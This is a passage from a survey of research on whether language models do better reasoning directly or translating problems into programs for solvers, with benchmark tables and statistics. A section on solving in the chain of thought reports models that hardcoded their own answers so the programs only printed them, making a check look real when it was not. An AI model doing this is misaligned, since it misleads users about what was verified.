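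Translation did worst on the trip-planning problems. In one of them, a traveler has seven days and wants to spend four in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, with a workshop in Tallinn on days 6 and 7. The stays add up to nine days, so the trip is possible only if a day of travel counts for both cities: Madrid on days 1 to 4, Dublin on days 4 to 6, and Tallinn on days 6 and 7. The problem never states this rule, and the only hint is a sample answer in which one stay ends on the day the next begins.

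A model that looks for an itinerary soon runs into the two extra days and has to reinterpret "day", which it can fail to do if it only writes constraints sentence by sentence. Direct reasoning may have done better on trips partly because trying to solve a problem sometimes reveals what it means.

### Solving the puzzle anyway

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues also labeled 160 chains of thought that R1 and Qwen3 wrote before their programs. Fewer than half of R1's and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about the code. In many of the others, the model tried values, ruled some out and backtracked, as if it had to give the answer itself.

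Sometimes a model worked out the answer itself and wrote it straight into the program. For a trip through Bucharest, Lyon and Porto, o3-mini worked out in the program's comments that the flights fall on days 7 and 13, then had Python print the finished itinerary, so running the program did not check the answer. *Know Your Limits* (2026), which tested five models on legal contracts, found a similar shortcut when models had to do the formal logic in their own text. They reported conclusions without working through the logic, and a solver reached different ones.

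In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm the solving does. They collected 2,000 responses from three newer reasoning models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Although they prompted the models to leave the solving to the program, 85% of the chains of thought contained some solving, which took up 24% of all the reasoning tokens.

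The programs usually calculated the answer again, so most of this work was redundant. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of the answer from the chain of thought, and 47 of those simply printed it. When the chain of thought had the wrong answer, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong, while 32% of the 84 that ran their own search found the right one. Another 37 of the 84 repeated the wrong answer, probably because the model had misread the problem before it started either task.

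Responses that devoted a larger share to solving the problem did not contain worse programs. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues compared responses to the same problem and found that a ten-point increase in that share was associated with a 0.7-point rise in accuracy (95% confidence interval −1.1 to +2.2). Responses with no solving were right 9 points less often, mainly because 25% of their programs crashed, compared with 12% of programs in the other responses. Working through the problem may help a model write code that runs.

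The researchers also replaced the values in each problem with placeholders, which the program received only when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving without lowering accuracy, so the solving seems to waste tokens without harming the program much. However, all three models had reasoning training, so the study cannot show how well they would have translated the problems without it.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

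Some models let the user switch long reasoning on or off. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) tested two Qwen3 models in both modes on translating sentences into first-order logic and found the same average accuracy with reasoning on and off. In *LiveFMBench* (2026), where models write formal specifications from plain-language requirements, reasoning helped on both single and repeated attempts.

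A third test shows how an unfamiliar language can hide such a gain. *DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on writing programs in Datalog, a relative of Prolog that programmers use to analyze large codebases. In each of the 136 tasks, a program counts as right only if its output is exactly correct on data the model never sees.

The software that runs the programs, Soufflé, requires a declaration for every relation. A program that finds cousins, for instance, might define a helper relation called `sibling`. Without a line such as `.decl sibling(x: symbol, y: symbol)`, Soufflé rejects the whole program, even if every rule is correct. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore also scored the programs after software had added any missing declarations, without touching the rules. These are the percentages for DeepSeek V4 Flash:

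| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Program compiles | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Right as written | 45.3 | 43.4 |
| Right with missing declarations added | 57.1 | 43.4 |

Programs written with reasoning on compiled less often than those written with reasoning off, and the two sets scored about the same. Once the missing declarations were added, the programs written with reasoning on scored nearly 14 points higher (z = 2.3). Reasoning had improved the programs' logic, but the missing declarations had hidden most of the improvement.

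Both modes use the same trained weights, so switching reasoning off does not undo the training. These tests can't rule out the hypothesis, but they provide no evidence that reasoning at length makes a model translate worse.

### Why blocks are easier than trips

In BlocksWorld, a robot arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks, one block at a time. For *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 such problems with 5 to 100 blocks. Language models either listed the moves themselves or described the problem in PDDL, a language for planning problems, and left a solver to find the moves.

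By 30 blocks, all three models Jiang and colleagues tested scored 20% or less when listing the moves. Translation stayed accurate on much larger problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% up to 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a chat model, stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks but fell to 30% at 100. When it was given one sentence at a time to translate, its score returned to 100%.

The trip and meeting problems gave a very different result. Even with revisions, Python programs usually did less than half as well on the most constrained fifth of problems as on the least constrained fifth. Much of the difference comes from what the model has to write. For BlocksWorld, the prompt already contained the rules of movement in PDDL, much as Kordjamshidi and colleagues supplied the tax law in Prolog. The model only had to list the starting and goal positions, and nearly every statement had a matching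 line of code. For example, "Block 3 is on top of block 5" becomes `(on block3 block5)`. For a trip, the model must also work out the rules, and in Python it must design the search too.

Jiang and colleagues tested how much the line-by-line match mattered by shortening the descriptions. A single sentence might say that a stack contains a certain number of odd-numbered blocks in increasing order, which takes dozens of lines of PDDL to write out. Models almost never solved these problems by listing the moves, and even Gemini became much worse at translating them. Gemini recovered to 100% when it wrote a short Python program to generate the PDDL.

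The high scores are also weaker evidence of finding plans than they seem. According to a later version of the paper, the solver often crashed on the large problems, so Jiang and colleagues checked whether the PDDL matched a reference file. A matching file describes the problem correctly, but finding a plan to move the blocks still requires a solver that can handle the file.

### How the language and the prompt change the result

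Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, had open models write the same logical constraints in five formats. They scored each translation by comparing the situations it allows with those that the correct formula allows. Suppose the rule is that a car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear. Of the eight combinations of light, road and movement, this forbids only one. A model that leaves out the road forbids two. It allows six of the seven correct combinations and no wrong ones, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 6/7. The F1 score combines the two:

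```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
   = 2 × 1 × 6/7 / (1 + 6/7) = 0.92
```

These are the average F1 scores on the team's own benchmark of 18 tasks and on SATBench, a set of logic puzzles:

| Format | Own benchmark | SATBench |
|---|---|---|
| CPMpy (Python library) | 0.575 | 0.875 |
| SymPy (Python library) | 0.549 | 0.878 |
| PySAT (Python library) | 0.453 | 0.873 |
| DIMACS (numbered variables) | 0.364 | 0.699 |
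| Plain logical formulas | 0.331 | 0.920 |

Plain formulas came last on one benchmark and first on the other, so no format was best on both. The prompt also affected the scores. On the team's own benchmark, a more detailed task description raised the average from 0.330 to 0.455, and asking for a chain of thought raised it from 0.437 to 0.472.

Some languages are also a poor match for the problem. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) compares solvers like Z3 with Answer Set Programming (ASP), a declarative language with built-in support for rules that have exceptions. On a test of such rules, models scored 92.9% with ASP and 35.8% with solvers like Z3, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. ASP did worse than those solvers on the largest house puzzles.

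A model can understand a problem and still fail to express it as a formal program. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, gave Google's Gemma 4 31B 77 problems of seven kinds. The model got 76 right with chain of thought, and 65 right when it wrote answer set programming (ASP) code without any repairs. The 12 ASP failures were the 12 duty rosters, all of which it had solved by direct reasoning. It apparently couldn't write the ASP rules that count how many people work each day and how many shifts each person has.

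### The cost of calling a tool

A model that uses a tool during its reasoning has to follow a calling protocol: write a request in a set format, wait for the reply and continue from there. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tested what this costs on GSM8K problems, most of them reworded or padded with irrelevant text. The tool was a calculator, and these are the percentages of problems solved:

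| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-style prompt, no tool | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Tool that returns a dummy reply | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

All three models did worse with a calculator than without one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop of 28 to 54 points between the second and third rows to the protocol, and the 21 to 28 points regained in the last row to the calculator. This probably exaggerates both effects, because a dummy reply can mislead a model, but it does not change the net loss of 14 to 33 points. The irrelevant text did not cause the loss, since the models also lost 16 to 40 points on the original problems.

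The protocol also affected the gaps between models. Qwen3-32B led Qwen3-4B by 6 points with chain of thought and by 24 points with the calculator. Scores on a test with tools can therefore depend on familiarity with the calling format as well as skill at the problem. Zhang and colleagues used an add-on that decides whether the model should take another step before answering. It recovered about three quarters of Qwen3-4B's loss but only 5% of GPT-4.1-mini's.

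These are small or older models, and the results may not hold for newer ones with more training in tool use. The results also apply less to a pipeline in which the model writes a single program and never sees the solver's output.

### What another attempt can repair

If a model can correct an error once it sees it, the error is poor evidence that the model can't translate problems into formal programs. On *DatalogBench*, 27% of the programs written in a single attempt failed to compile, and 15% compiled but gave wrong results. Of the programs that failed to compile, more than half had a helper relation with a missing declaration or an unclear type, and another quarter contained syntax that Soufflé does not accept, some of it from other languages.

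Li, Jiang and colleagues then let two coding agents test their programs on a sample of data and correct them, over up to four turns. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, raised that model's score from 53.2% to 83.1%. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, raised its model's score from 64.2% to 86.8%. This is how the average number of failures in each run of 136 tasks changed:

| | Does not compile | Compiles but fails |
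|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt | 35.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 0.3 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, one attempt | 19.7 | 29.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 0.3 | 17.0 |

When the models had a compiler, sample data and several turns, Soufflé rejected almost none of their programs, so the earlier rejections came from an unfamiliar dialect and the lack of a second attempt. Many of the logic errors remained, mostly in tasks that need recursion, where a relation is defined in terms of itself, as when an ancestor is a parent or an ancestor of a parent. These errors are better evidence of a limit in ability because they persisted despite the extra help.

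Solver feedback has to be informative, because a report that no solution exists can mean either that the problem is impossible or that the model has written a wrong constraint. In Sarkar's study, a weaker model that received only the solver's message kept editing its program and invented solutions to 79% of the impossible problems. When it also received the smallest set of its constraints that contradict one another, the rate fell to 7%.

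On this evidence, most of R1's failures on the tax cases are a poor measure of its ability to translate because R1, unlike GPT-4o in He and Wang's tests, had no chance to fix its programs. The wrong constraints in the trip and meeting programs are more serious because those programs ran without any sign of a mistake. Gemma's roster failures fall between the two in seriousness. The model interpreted the problem correctly but had a poor command of one language, and repairs fixed only four of the 12.

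The Llama pair in the tax experiment is the best remaining support for the training hypothesis, because most of the reasoning version's programs ran but gave the wrong tax. But one pair is not enough to tell whether reasoning training in general has this effect or only DeepSeek's training of that model.

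## One general ability or two separate strengths

The reversals in the tax experiment suggest that working out an answer in text and writing a program for a solver are separate strengths. But across many other benchmarks, models that score well on one tend to score well on the rest, as if they differed mainly in a single general ability. Both can be true, because two sets of scores can be highly correlated and still rank many pairs of models in opposite orders.

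### The argument for two strengths

The argument has four steps:

1. Direct reasoning and writing for a solver require different operations.
2. Some models are relatively better at direct reasoning, and others at writing for a solver.
3. These differences persist across tasks and prompts.
4. Tests of the two routes therefore measure different abilities.

There is good evidence that the operations differ. Tong and colleagues found that models often make mistakes when they execute in text a program that Python runs correctly. In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had language models extract facts from legal, medical and mathematical sources and pass them to a solver. On problems with long derivations, most of the gain in accuracy came from having software do the derivation. But the two routes also overlap, because both begin with reading the problem. A model can reach the same wrong answer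 by inventing a reasoning step or by giving the solver an invented premise.

Models also differ in their relative strength at direct reasoning and code generation, as the argument requires, at least within single experiments. GPT-5 and o3 changed places on the tax cases, as did Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codestral on the algorithmic tasks.

The claim that such differences persist is the weakest step in the argument. Most of the clearest reversals come from the same 100 tax cases, and the later tests by Kordjamshidi and colleagues reused those cases or altered versions of them. Jurayj and colleagues note that tax cases are unlike the usual math problems, which need a small set of universal rules that models learn in training. In a tax case, the rules are in a document supplied with the question. A model that struggles to turn such a document into Prolog may have no trouble writing a program for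 a timetable. The ranking of DeepSeek-R1 and V3, for instance, reversed on the tax cases but not on the scheduling problems and puzzles of Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues. Prompts also affect scores, as GPT-4.1's lower few-shot score with random examples showed.

Even a lasting difference might not reflect a difference in ability. If a model kept misplacing Prolog's punctuation, it would do badly on every task that required Prolog but recover when the testers switched to Python, so its solver scores in Prolog would measure its familiarity with that language.

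### Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others

The case for one general ability rests on correlations between benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores Are Well Correlated, Even Across Domains* (2026), Emberson and Edelman of the research group Epoch AI used the group's own collection of benchmark results. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so they kept only a set in which every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. That left 15 benchmarks, though another passage of the analysis gives 17. They calculated a rank correlation for each pair and sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other.

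| Pairs of benchmarks | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.73 |
| Same category | 0.79 |
| Different categories | 0.68 |

A model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, cite this as a sign of "a shared underlying capability", as part of their argument that translating mathematics into formal language could advance AI reasoning in general.

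Emberson and Edelman acknowledge two weaknesses in the correlations. Some are based on very few models, and with only five, even a rank correlation of 0.9 is not statistically significant. The models on some benchmarks were also released years apart. METR's Time Horizons, which estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any two benchmarks will rank Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL, even if they rank most current models differently. Similarly, shoe size and reading skill are correlated in a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, but shoe size doesn't help identify the best reader in a class of ten-year-olds.

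*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) avoided the missing scores by using 96 entries from one leaderboard, all with results on the same twelve benchmarks. Each entry is a model at one reasoning setting, so a few models appear more than once. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Zhu then applied factor analysis, which explains many correlated scores with a few hidden quantities called factors. With three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. Release date alone explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to +33 percentage points.

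*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant factor, which explained 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Its scores came from the same leaderboard, so it is not independent confirmation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor on a different leaderboard, of open models, is largely a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu, adjusting those scores for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

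A single number also misses some of what the benchmarks share. Zhu used the other benchmarks to predict scores on four tests of professional or agentic work. A simple average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but statistically significant, although the average did better with another family of prediction methods that fitted the data less well.

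None of these analyses compares direct reasoning and solver use on the same problems. The correlation between mathematics and coding is still relevant, because a coding test, like a translation task, requires the model to turn a description in words into a working program. The correlation fits the finding by Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues that models that were better at direct reasoning were often better at translation too.

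### How often models change places when scores are correlated

Suppose that models' scores in two settings follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation r. Pick two models at random. Let x be model A's lead over model B in direct reasoning and y its lead with a solver, each divided by its standard deviation. The two leads are then related by:

```
y = r·x + √(1 − r²)·z
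```

Here z is a random quantity that has the same spread as x but no connection to it. On a graph of x against z, the points for many random pairs scatter equally in all directions. The order of the models changes when x and y have opposite signs. This happens in two opposite wedges of the graph, each with an angle of arccos(r), out of a full circle of 2π. The probability is therefore:

```
P(order changes) = 2·arccos(r) / 2π = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π
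```

| Correlation between the two settings | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

Twelve models make 66 pairs. Even with a correlation of 0.9, about nine of those pairs would change order, so anyone who searches a table of that size for reversals will probably find some.

The formula, applied to Epoch AI's medians, implies that about 20% of model pairs change order between two benchmarks in the same category, and 25% between benchmarks in different categories. Most of the disagreement therefore appears even within a category, and some of it is due to chance. In the tax experiment, three of the ten pairs among the five largest models changed order between direct reasoning and zero-shot translation, and five did between direct reasoning and few-shot translation. Those shares are higher, but they come from only five models,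 and several of the leads were only one or two cases.

Closely matched models change places more often because a small difference is enough to reverse a small lead. If A leads B by d standard deviations of the direct scores, the probability becomes:

```
P(order changes, given d) = Φ( −r·d / √(2(1 − r²)) )
```

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value.

| Lead in direct reasoning | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
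|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 46% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 23% |
| 1 | 17% | 7% |
| 2 | 3% | 0.2% |

Suppose the models that Dana's tax office could buy have direct scores with a standard deviation of 20 points. With a correlation of 0.9 between direct and solver scores, a model that leads by 2 points has a 44% chance of falling behind when both get a solver, while a model that leads by 40 points is almost certain to stay ahead. The office is likely to be choosing among the best few models, whose scores tend to be close, so it will see reversals more often than it would with randomly chosen pairs. The differences can also be large enough to matter. If the solver scores have the same spread, two models that tie in direct reasoning would typically differ by about 12 points with a solver.

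Some reversals are still unlikely under the formula. R1 led V3 by 52 tax cases in direct reasoning, which is more than two standard deviations of the five large models' scores. With a correlation of 0.8, a lead that large would disappear only about 1% of the time. This reversal therefore needs a separate explanation, and R1's failed programs account for most of it.

### Ordinary models with a Python interpreter

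If the two strengths are partly separate, a model that is weaker at long reasoning might make up for it by writing code. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*. They used four pairs of models, each with an ordinary chat model and a comparable reasoning model. Their method, CodeAdapt, gave the chat model a Python interpreter and up to ten turns to reason in text, run code and see the results.

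The chat model also received two solved examples, which it had produced itself. It first attempted five practice problems for each task. The method then selected the solutions that helped the model most when it used them as examples for the other practice problems. The reasoning models had no interpreter. These are the average scores of the four models of each kind:

| Task | Chat models, chain of thought | Chat models, CodeAdapt | Reasoning models |
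|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 35.2 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Writing under constraints (Collie) | 26.5 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| Reading comprehension (MuSR) | 56.2 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Listing unrelated words | 76.1 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Correcting typos | 52.3 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Reaching a target number (Countdown) | 39.7 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 35.0 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
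| House puzzles | 51.2 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

The chat models with CodeAdapt did better than their reasoning counterparts on six tasks, tied on the house puzzles and did clearly worse on competition mathematics. Three of the four had a higher overall average. The largest gain, reported as 22.9%, is relative. DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.2 and R1 scored 54.7, a difference of 12.5 points. Those averages weight every problem equally, and more than half of the problems are from IFBench and Collie. If every task is weighted equally, V3's lead is 8 points.

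This comparison is one-sided, because R1 had no interpreter and might have gained just as much from one. The study still shows that code and a few examples can replace reasoning training on some tasks. The chat models also cost less to run, because they used 10% to 81% fewer tokens. The substitution works least well on competition mathematics, where the hard part is often finding an approach, which Python cannot do for the model. Zhang, Colas and colleagues found that about 80% of the reasoning in one model's solutions to house puzzles was in code, compared with about 20% on competition mathematics.

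V3 benefited much more from a Python interpreter when it also had examples. With every task counted equally, it averaged 44.7 with chain of thought, 50.1 with examples but no code, 50.6 with code but no examples, and 70.1 with both. It apparently had to learn how to use Python for each kind of task before the interpreter helped much.

The four chat models did every task with both chain of thought and CodeAdapt, so their rankings can be compared fairly. The small model Qwen3-30B beat V3 by 49.8 to 39.6 with chain of thought and lost by 59.6 to 67.2 with CodeAdapt. Both leads are significant (z = 4.4 and 3.4), so this is a reversal outside tax law. But the two leads are not both significant on any one of the eight tasks. V3's lead with CodeAdapt comes from Collie, where it was also ahead with chain of thought. Without Collie, Qwen3-30B leads in both settings, by about 58 to 41 with chain of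 thought and 66 to 64 with CodeAdapt.

Countdown shows a much larger reversal within a single task. In each problem, the model must combine the numbers from 1 to 10 into a different target. With chain of thought, Qwen3-30B solved 90 of the 95 problems and Qwen2.5-Coder solved 5. With CodeAdapt, Qwen2.5-Coder solved all 95 and Qwen3-30B solved 83. However, one search program can solve every problem, and a model that has such a program among its examples only needs to copy it and change the target. The result may therefore depend on what each model happened to write during five practice problems.

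### A test that could decide

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) set out two requirements for deciding whether tests measure different abilities. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits agree less closely. An attempt to measure social intelligence in the 1930s failed on both counts. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and with tests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so there was no evidence of a separate social ability.

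Campbell and Fiske also warned that every score reflects the measurement method as well as the trait. In one study, schoolchildren's ratings of one another for courtesy and for honesty correlated at 0.74, while their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Separating the trait from the method therefore requires measuring several traits, each by several methods.

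In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks of the same kind agreed with each other. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. The researchers did not control for overall model quality, which may explain why reasoning and knowledge look alike. They also could not fully separate subject from method, because existing benchmarks do not test every subject by every method.

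To test the two routes in this way, researchers would take several tasks, such as tax cases, trips and house puzzles, and run the same models on each task by both routes. The three explanations predict different patterns of correlation:

| Scores compared | One general ability | Two separate strengths | Skill specific to each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same route, different tasks | High | High | Low |
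| Same task, different routes | High | Low | High |
| Different task and route | High | Low | Low |

The solver route should include at least two languages, such as Python and Prolog, so that familiarity with one isn't mistaken for general skill at translation. Each test should also be repeated with new problems, because noise can make one ability look like two. In the tests by Kordjamshidi and colleagues, the rankings on original and altered tax cases correlated at 0.94 for direct reasoning but only about 0.34 for Prolog. Under a standard correction for noise, the expected correlation between the two routes would be at most about √(0.94 × 0.34), or 0.57, even if both relied on the same ability. The actual correlation was about 0.45, so noise could account for most of the apparent separation.

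Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues came close to this design but tested only six models. Even with 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.42 to 0.94, which is too wide to tell one ability from two. With 50 models, the interval would run from 0.67 to 0.88. The models would also need to be similar in age and size, or general progress from older to newer models would raise every correlation in the table.

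## How rankings move with prompts, tools and agent software

A reversal caused by a solver is less remarkable if relabeling the answer options also changes the ranking. The solver is one part of the elicitation setting, and several studies from 2026 varied other parts: the prompt, the scoring rule, the tools, and the software that runs a model as an agent. Some of these changes reorder models about as much as adding Prolog did in the tax experiment.

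### Twenty-six ways to ask the same question

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations. The models had 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the questions came from four well-known benchmarks.

In 24 of the configurations, the model wrote its answer. These combined six orders of the options with four slightly different prompt formats, which varied details such as whether the options were labeled with letters or digits. In the other two, software instead calculated the probability the model assigned to each option's text, adjusted it for length, and took the highest-scoring option as the answer. This method, called likelihood scoring, is the default in widely used testing software. None of the 26 configurations was designed to make a model fail.

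| How the test presents and scores the options | Configurations | Models in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with periods | 6 | Gemma 4 31B (6) |
| Letters in parentheses | 6 | Gemma 4 31B (6) |
| Letters, with a request to answer by letter | 6 | Gemma 4 31B (4), Qwen3 14B (2) |
| Digits | 6 | Qwen3 14B (6) |
| Likelihood scoring | 2 | Llama 3.3 70B (1), Mixtral 8x7B (1) |

With lettered options in their original order, which Parupudi treats as the standard setup, Gemma scores 88% and Qwen 80%. When the options are labelled with digits instead, Qwen wins regardless of their order. Most wins by either model were not narrow. Gemma's median lead in the configurations it won was about 181 questions (4.9 percentage points), and Qwen's was about 98 questions (2.7 percentage points).

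Mixtral ranks 11th of 12 in the standard setup but first in one of the two likelihood configurations. It led there by only three questions, and Llama won the other configuration by one, so the order of those two models is due to chance. But likelihood scoring also dropped Gemma to ninth and tenth place, which is far too large a fall to be chance. Readers who consider likelihood scoring unfair to models trained for conversation can leave out those two configurations, which reduces the number of possible winners from four to two.

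Moving from the standard setup to another configuration changed the order of 29% of model pairs on average, or about 19 of 66. In the tax experiment, adding Prolog changed the order of three or five of the ten pairs, depending on the type of translation. The two effects are of similar size, although the models and tasks are too different for a close comparison. A better ranking with numbered options would not show that Qwen3 14B has a special ability to answer such questions. Likewise, a reversal with a solver is not enough to establish a separate ability, although a solver changes the model's work much more than new labels do.

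Parupudi calls a question config-fragile for a model if the model gets it right in some configurations and wrong in others. For example, a question about how much tax Dana owes is config-fragile if the model picks the correct amount, $5,875, when the options are labeled with letters but another amount when they are labeled with digits. On average, of the questions a model got right in the standard setup, it got 85% wrong in at least one other configuration.

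This definition is strict because one wrong answer in 26 is enough to meet it. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right each time would get all 26 right on only 6% of questions (0.9<sup>26</sup>). So the 85% figure does not mean that most right answers were lucky guesses.

Parupudi also compared models ranked next to each other and found that config-fragile questions accounted for 95.7% of the average gap between them. The two models were practically tied on the questions that both answered the same way throughout, but those stable questions made up only 2% to 9% of the test, depending on the pair. Even if the gap were spread evenly over all the questions, the other 91% to 98% would account for about that share of it. The changes of winner are better evidence that the configuration matters, but they may not carry over to the strongest commercial models or to tasks with open-ended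 answers, neither of which Parupudi tested.

### Materials science with and without Python

*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* (2026), an ICML paper, reports a much larger effect on a single model. On MatSciBench, a set of college-level materials science problems, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% with tools and 38% without them. The paper reran four benchmarks with different prompts and tools. Changing the prompt changed accuracy by 5 to 9 points, and the same kind of change could help on one type of task and hurt on another.

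A drop of 36 points in one model's score does not show that the ranking changed, because the other models might have lost just as much. It is also unclear how much of the drop came from the missing tools. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists o4-mini at 71.2% on the questions without images. It reports giving Python to the chat models but not to reasoning models such as o4-mini. If o4-mini can score 71% without tools, the 38% probably also reflects some other difference, such as the prompt, the choice of questions or how the testers marked the answers.

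The original paper does allow a comparison of rankings, because it tested five chat models both ways. One problem gives the stiffness of a steel and the energy it must absorb, and asks for the minimum strength. The model has to recall a formula and then calculate √(2 × 2.07 × 207,000), which is about 926. Python can do only the second part. These are the percentages solved on the 1,025 questions without images:

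| | Chain of thought | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 68.8 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.5 | 64.8 |

Llama moves from third place to first when Python is added, and three of the ten pairs of models change order. However, the top four models are within 1.8 points of one another both with and without Python, and the standard error of a gap between two models is about 2 points, so the order of those four is mostly chance. Claude is last both times and is the only model clearly behind the leader.

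### When the agent software does the work

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, for example by searching files, running commands and reading the results. The software that runs it, called a scaffold, provides the tools, carries out the model's requests and controls what the model sees next. Like a solver, a scaffold can take over work that some models would do better than others.

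*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Agents had to collect trade records from a simulated server that sometimes returned duplicates, then submit a clean list. The standard scaffold handled errors, removed duplicates and submitted the result. The submitted data was identical for all seven models, and each got a perfect score.

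When the models had to do these jobs themselves, four still got a perfect score, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. This was one task with five runs per model, but the pattern resembles the tax results, where supplying the law in Prolog brought very different models to similar scores. GPT-4o mini's zeros also resemble the Prolog programs that did not run, because it submitted nothing.

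Real scaffolds usually leave more of the work to the model. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how much scaffolds matter on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public software projects. An agent writes a code change, and the project's own tests determine whether it solved the issue. Liu and colleagues analyzed 134 results that teams had submitted between 2023 and 2025, without running any models themselves, and tried to identify the model and scaffold each team had used. Only 61 results named a single identifiable model.

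The choice of scaffold made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 issues, a range of 29.8 points. The top thirty entries on the leaderboard span only 8.8 points. To separate the two influences, Liu and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the part of the data where models and scaffolds overlapped:

```
score = overall level + scaffold effect + model effect
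```

In this formula, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 37.6 points, and the best and worst models by 47.9. The formula fits the scores almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence for it because, with ten scaffolds and seven models, it has 16 adjustable numbers and only 20 scores to match. The teams also chose their own combinations and put in different amounts of effort, so a scaffold may look better partly because its team worked harder.

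The formula assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally. Liu and colleagues tested this in nine cases where two models had each run with the same two scaffolds. In six cases, the gap between the scaffolds differed significantly between the models (an interaction). In two, the scaffold that did better with one model did worse with the other.

Those two cases are reversals in the order of scaffolds, which need not reverse the order of models. These invented percentages show the difference:

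| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 30 | 40 |

In the SWE-bench analysis, model A does better with scaffold X and model B does better with scaffold Y, but A beats B with both. The two models keep their order, but no fixed correction for the scaffold would give a fair ranking of models, because the better scaffold depends on the model.

### Fifteen customer-service tasks

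Zhang, Motaali and colleagues looked for changes in model order directly, using τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. They ran three models with the four scaffolds supplied with the benchmark, on the same 15 retail tasks each time. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
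| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o ties for first with one scaffold and comes last with another, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues describe the ranking as dependent on the scaffold. But only GPT-4o and Haiku change order. GPT-4o beats Haiku by one task with two of the scaffolds and loses by one task with ReAct.

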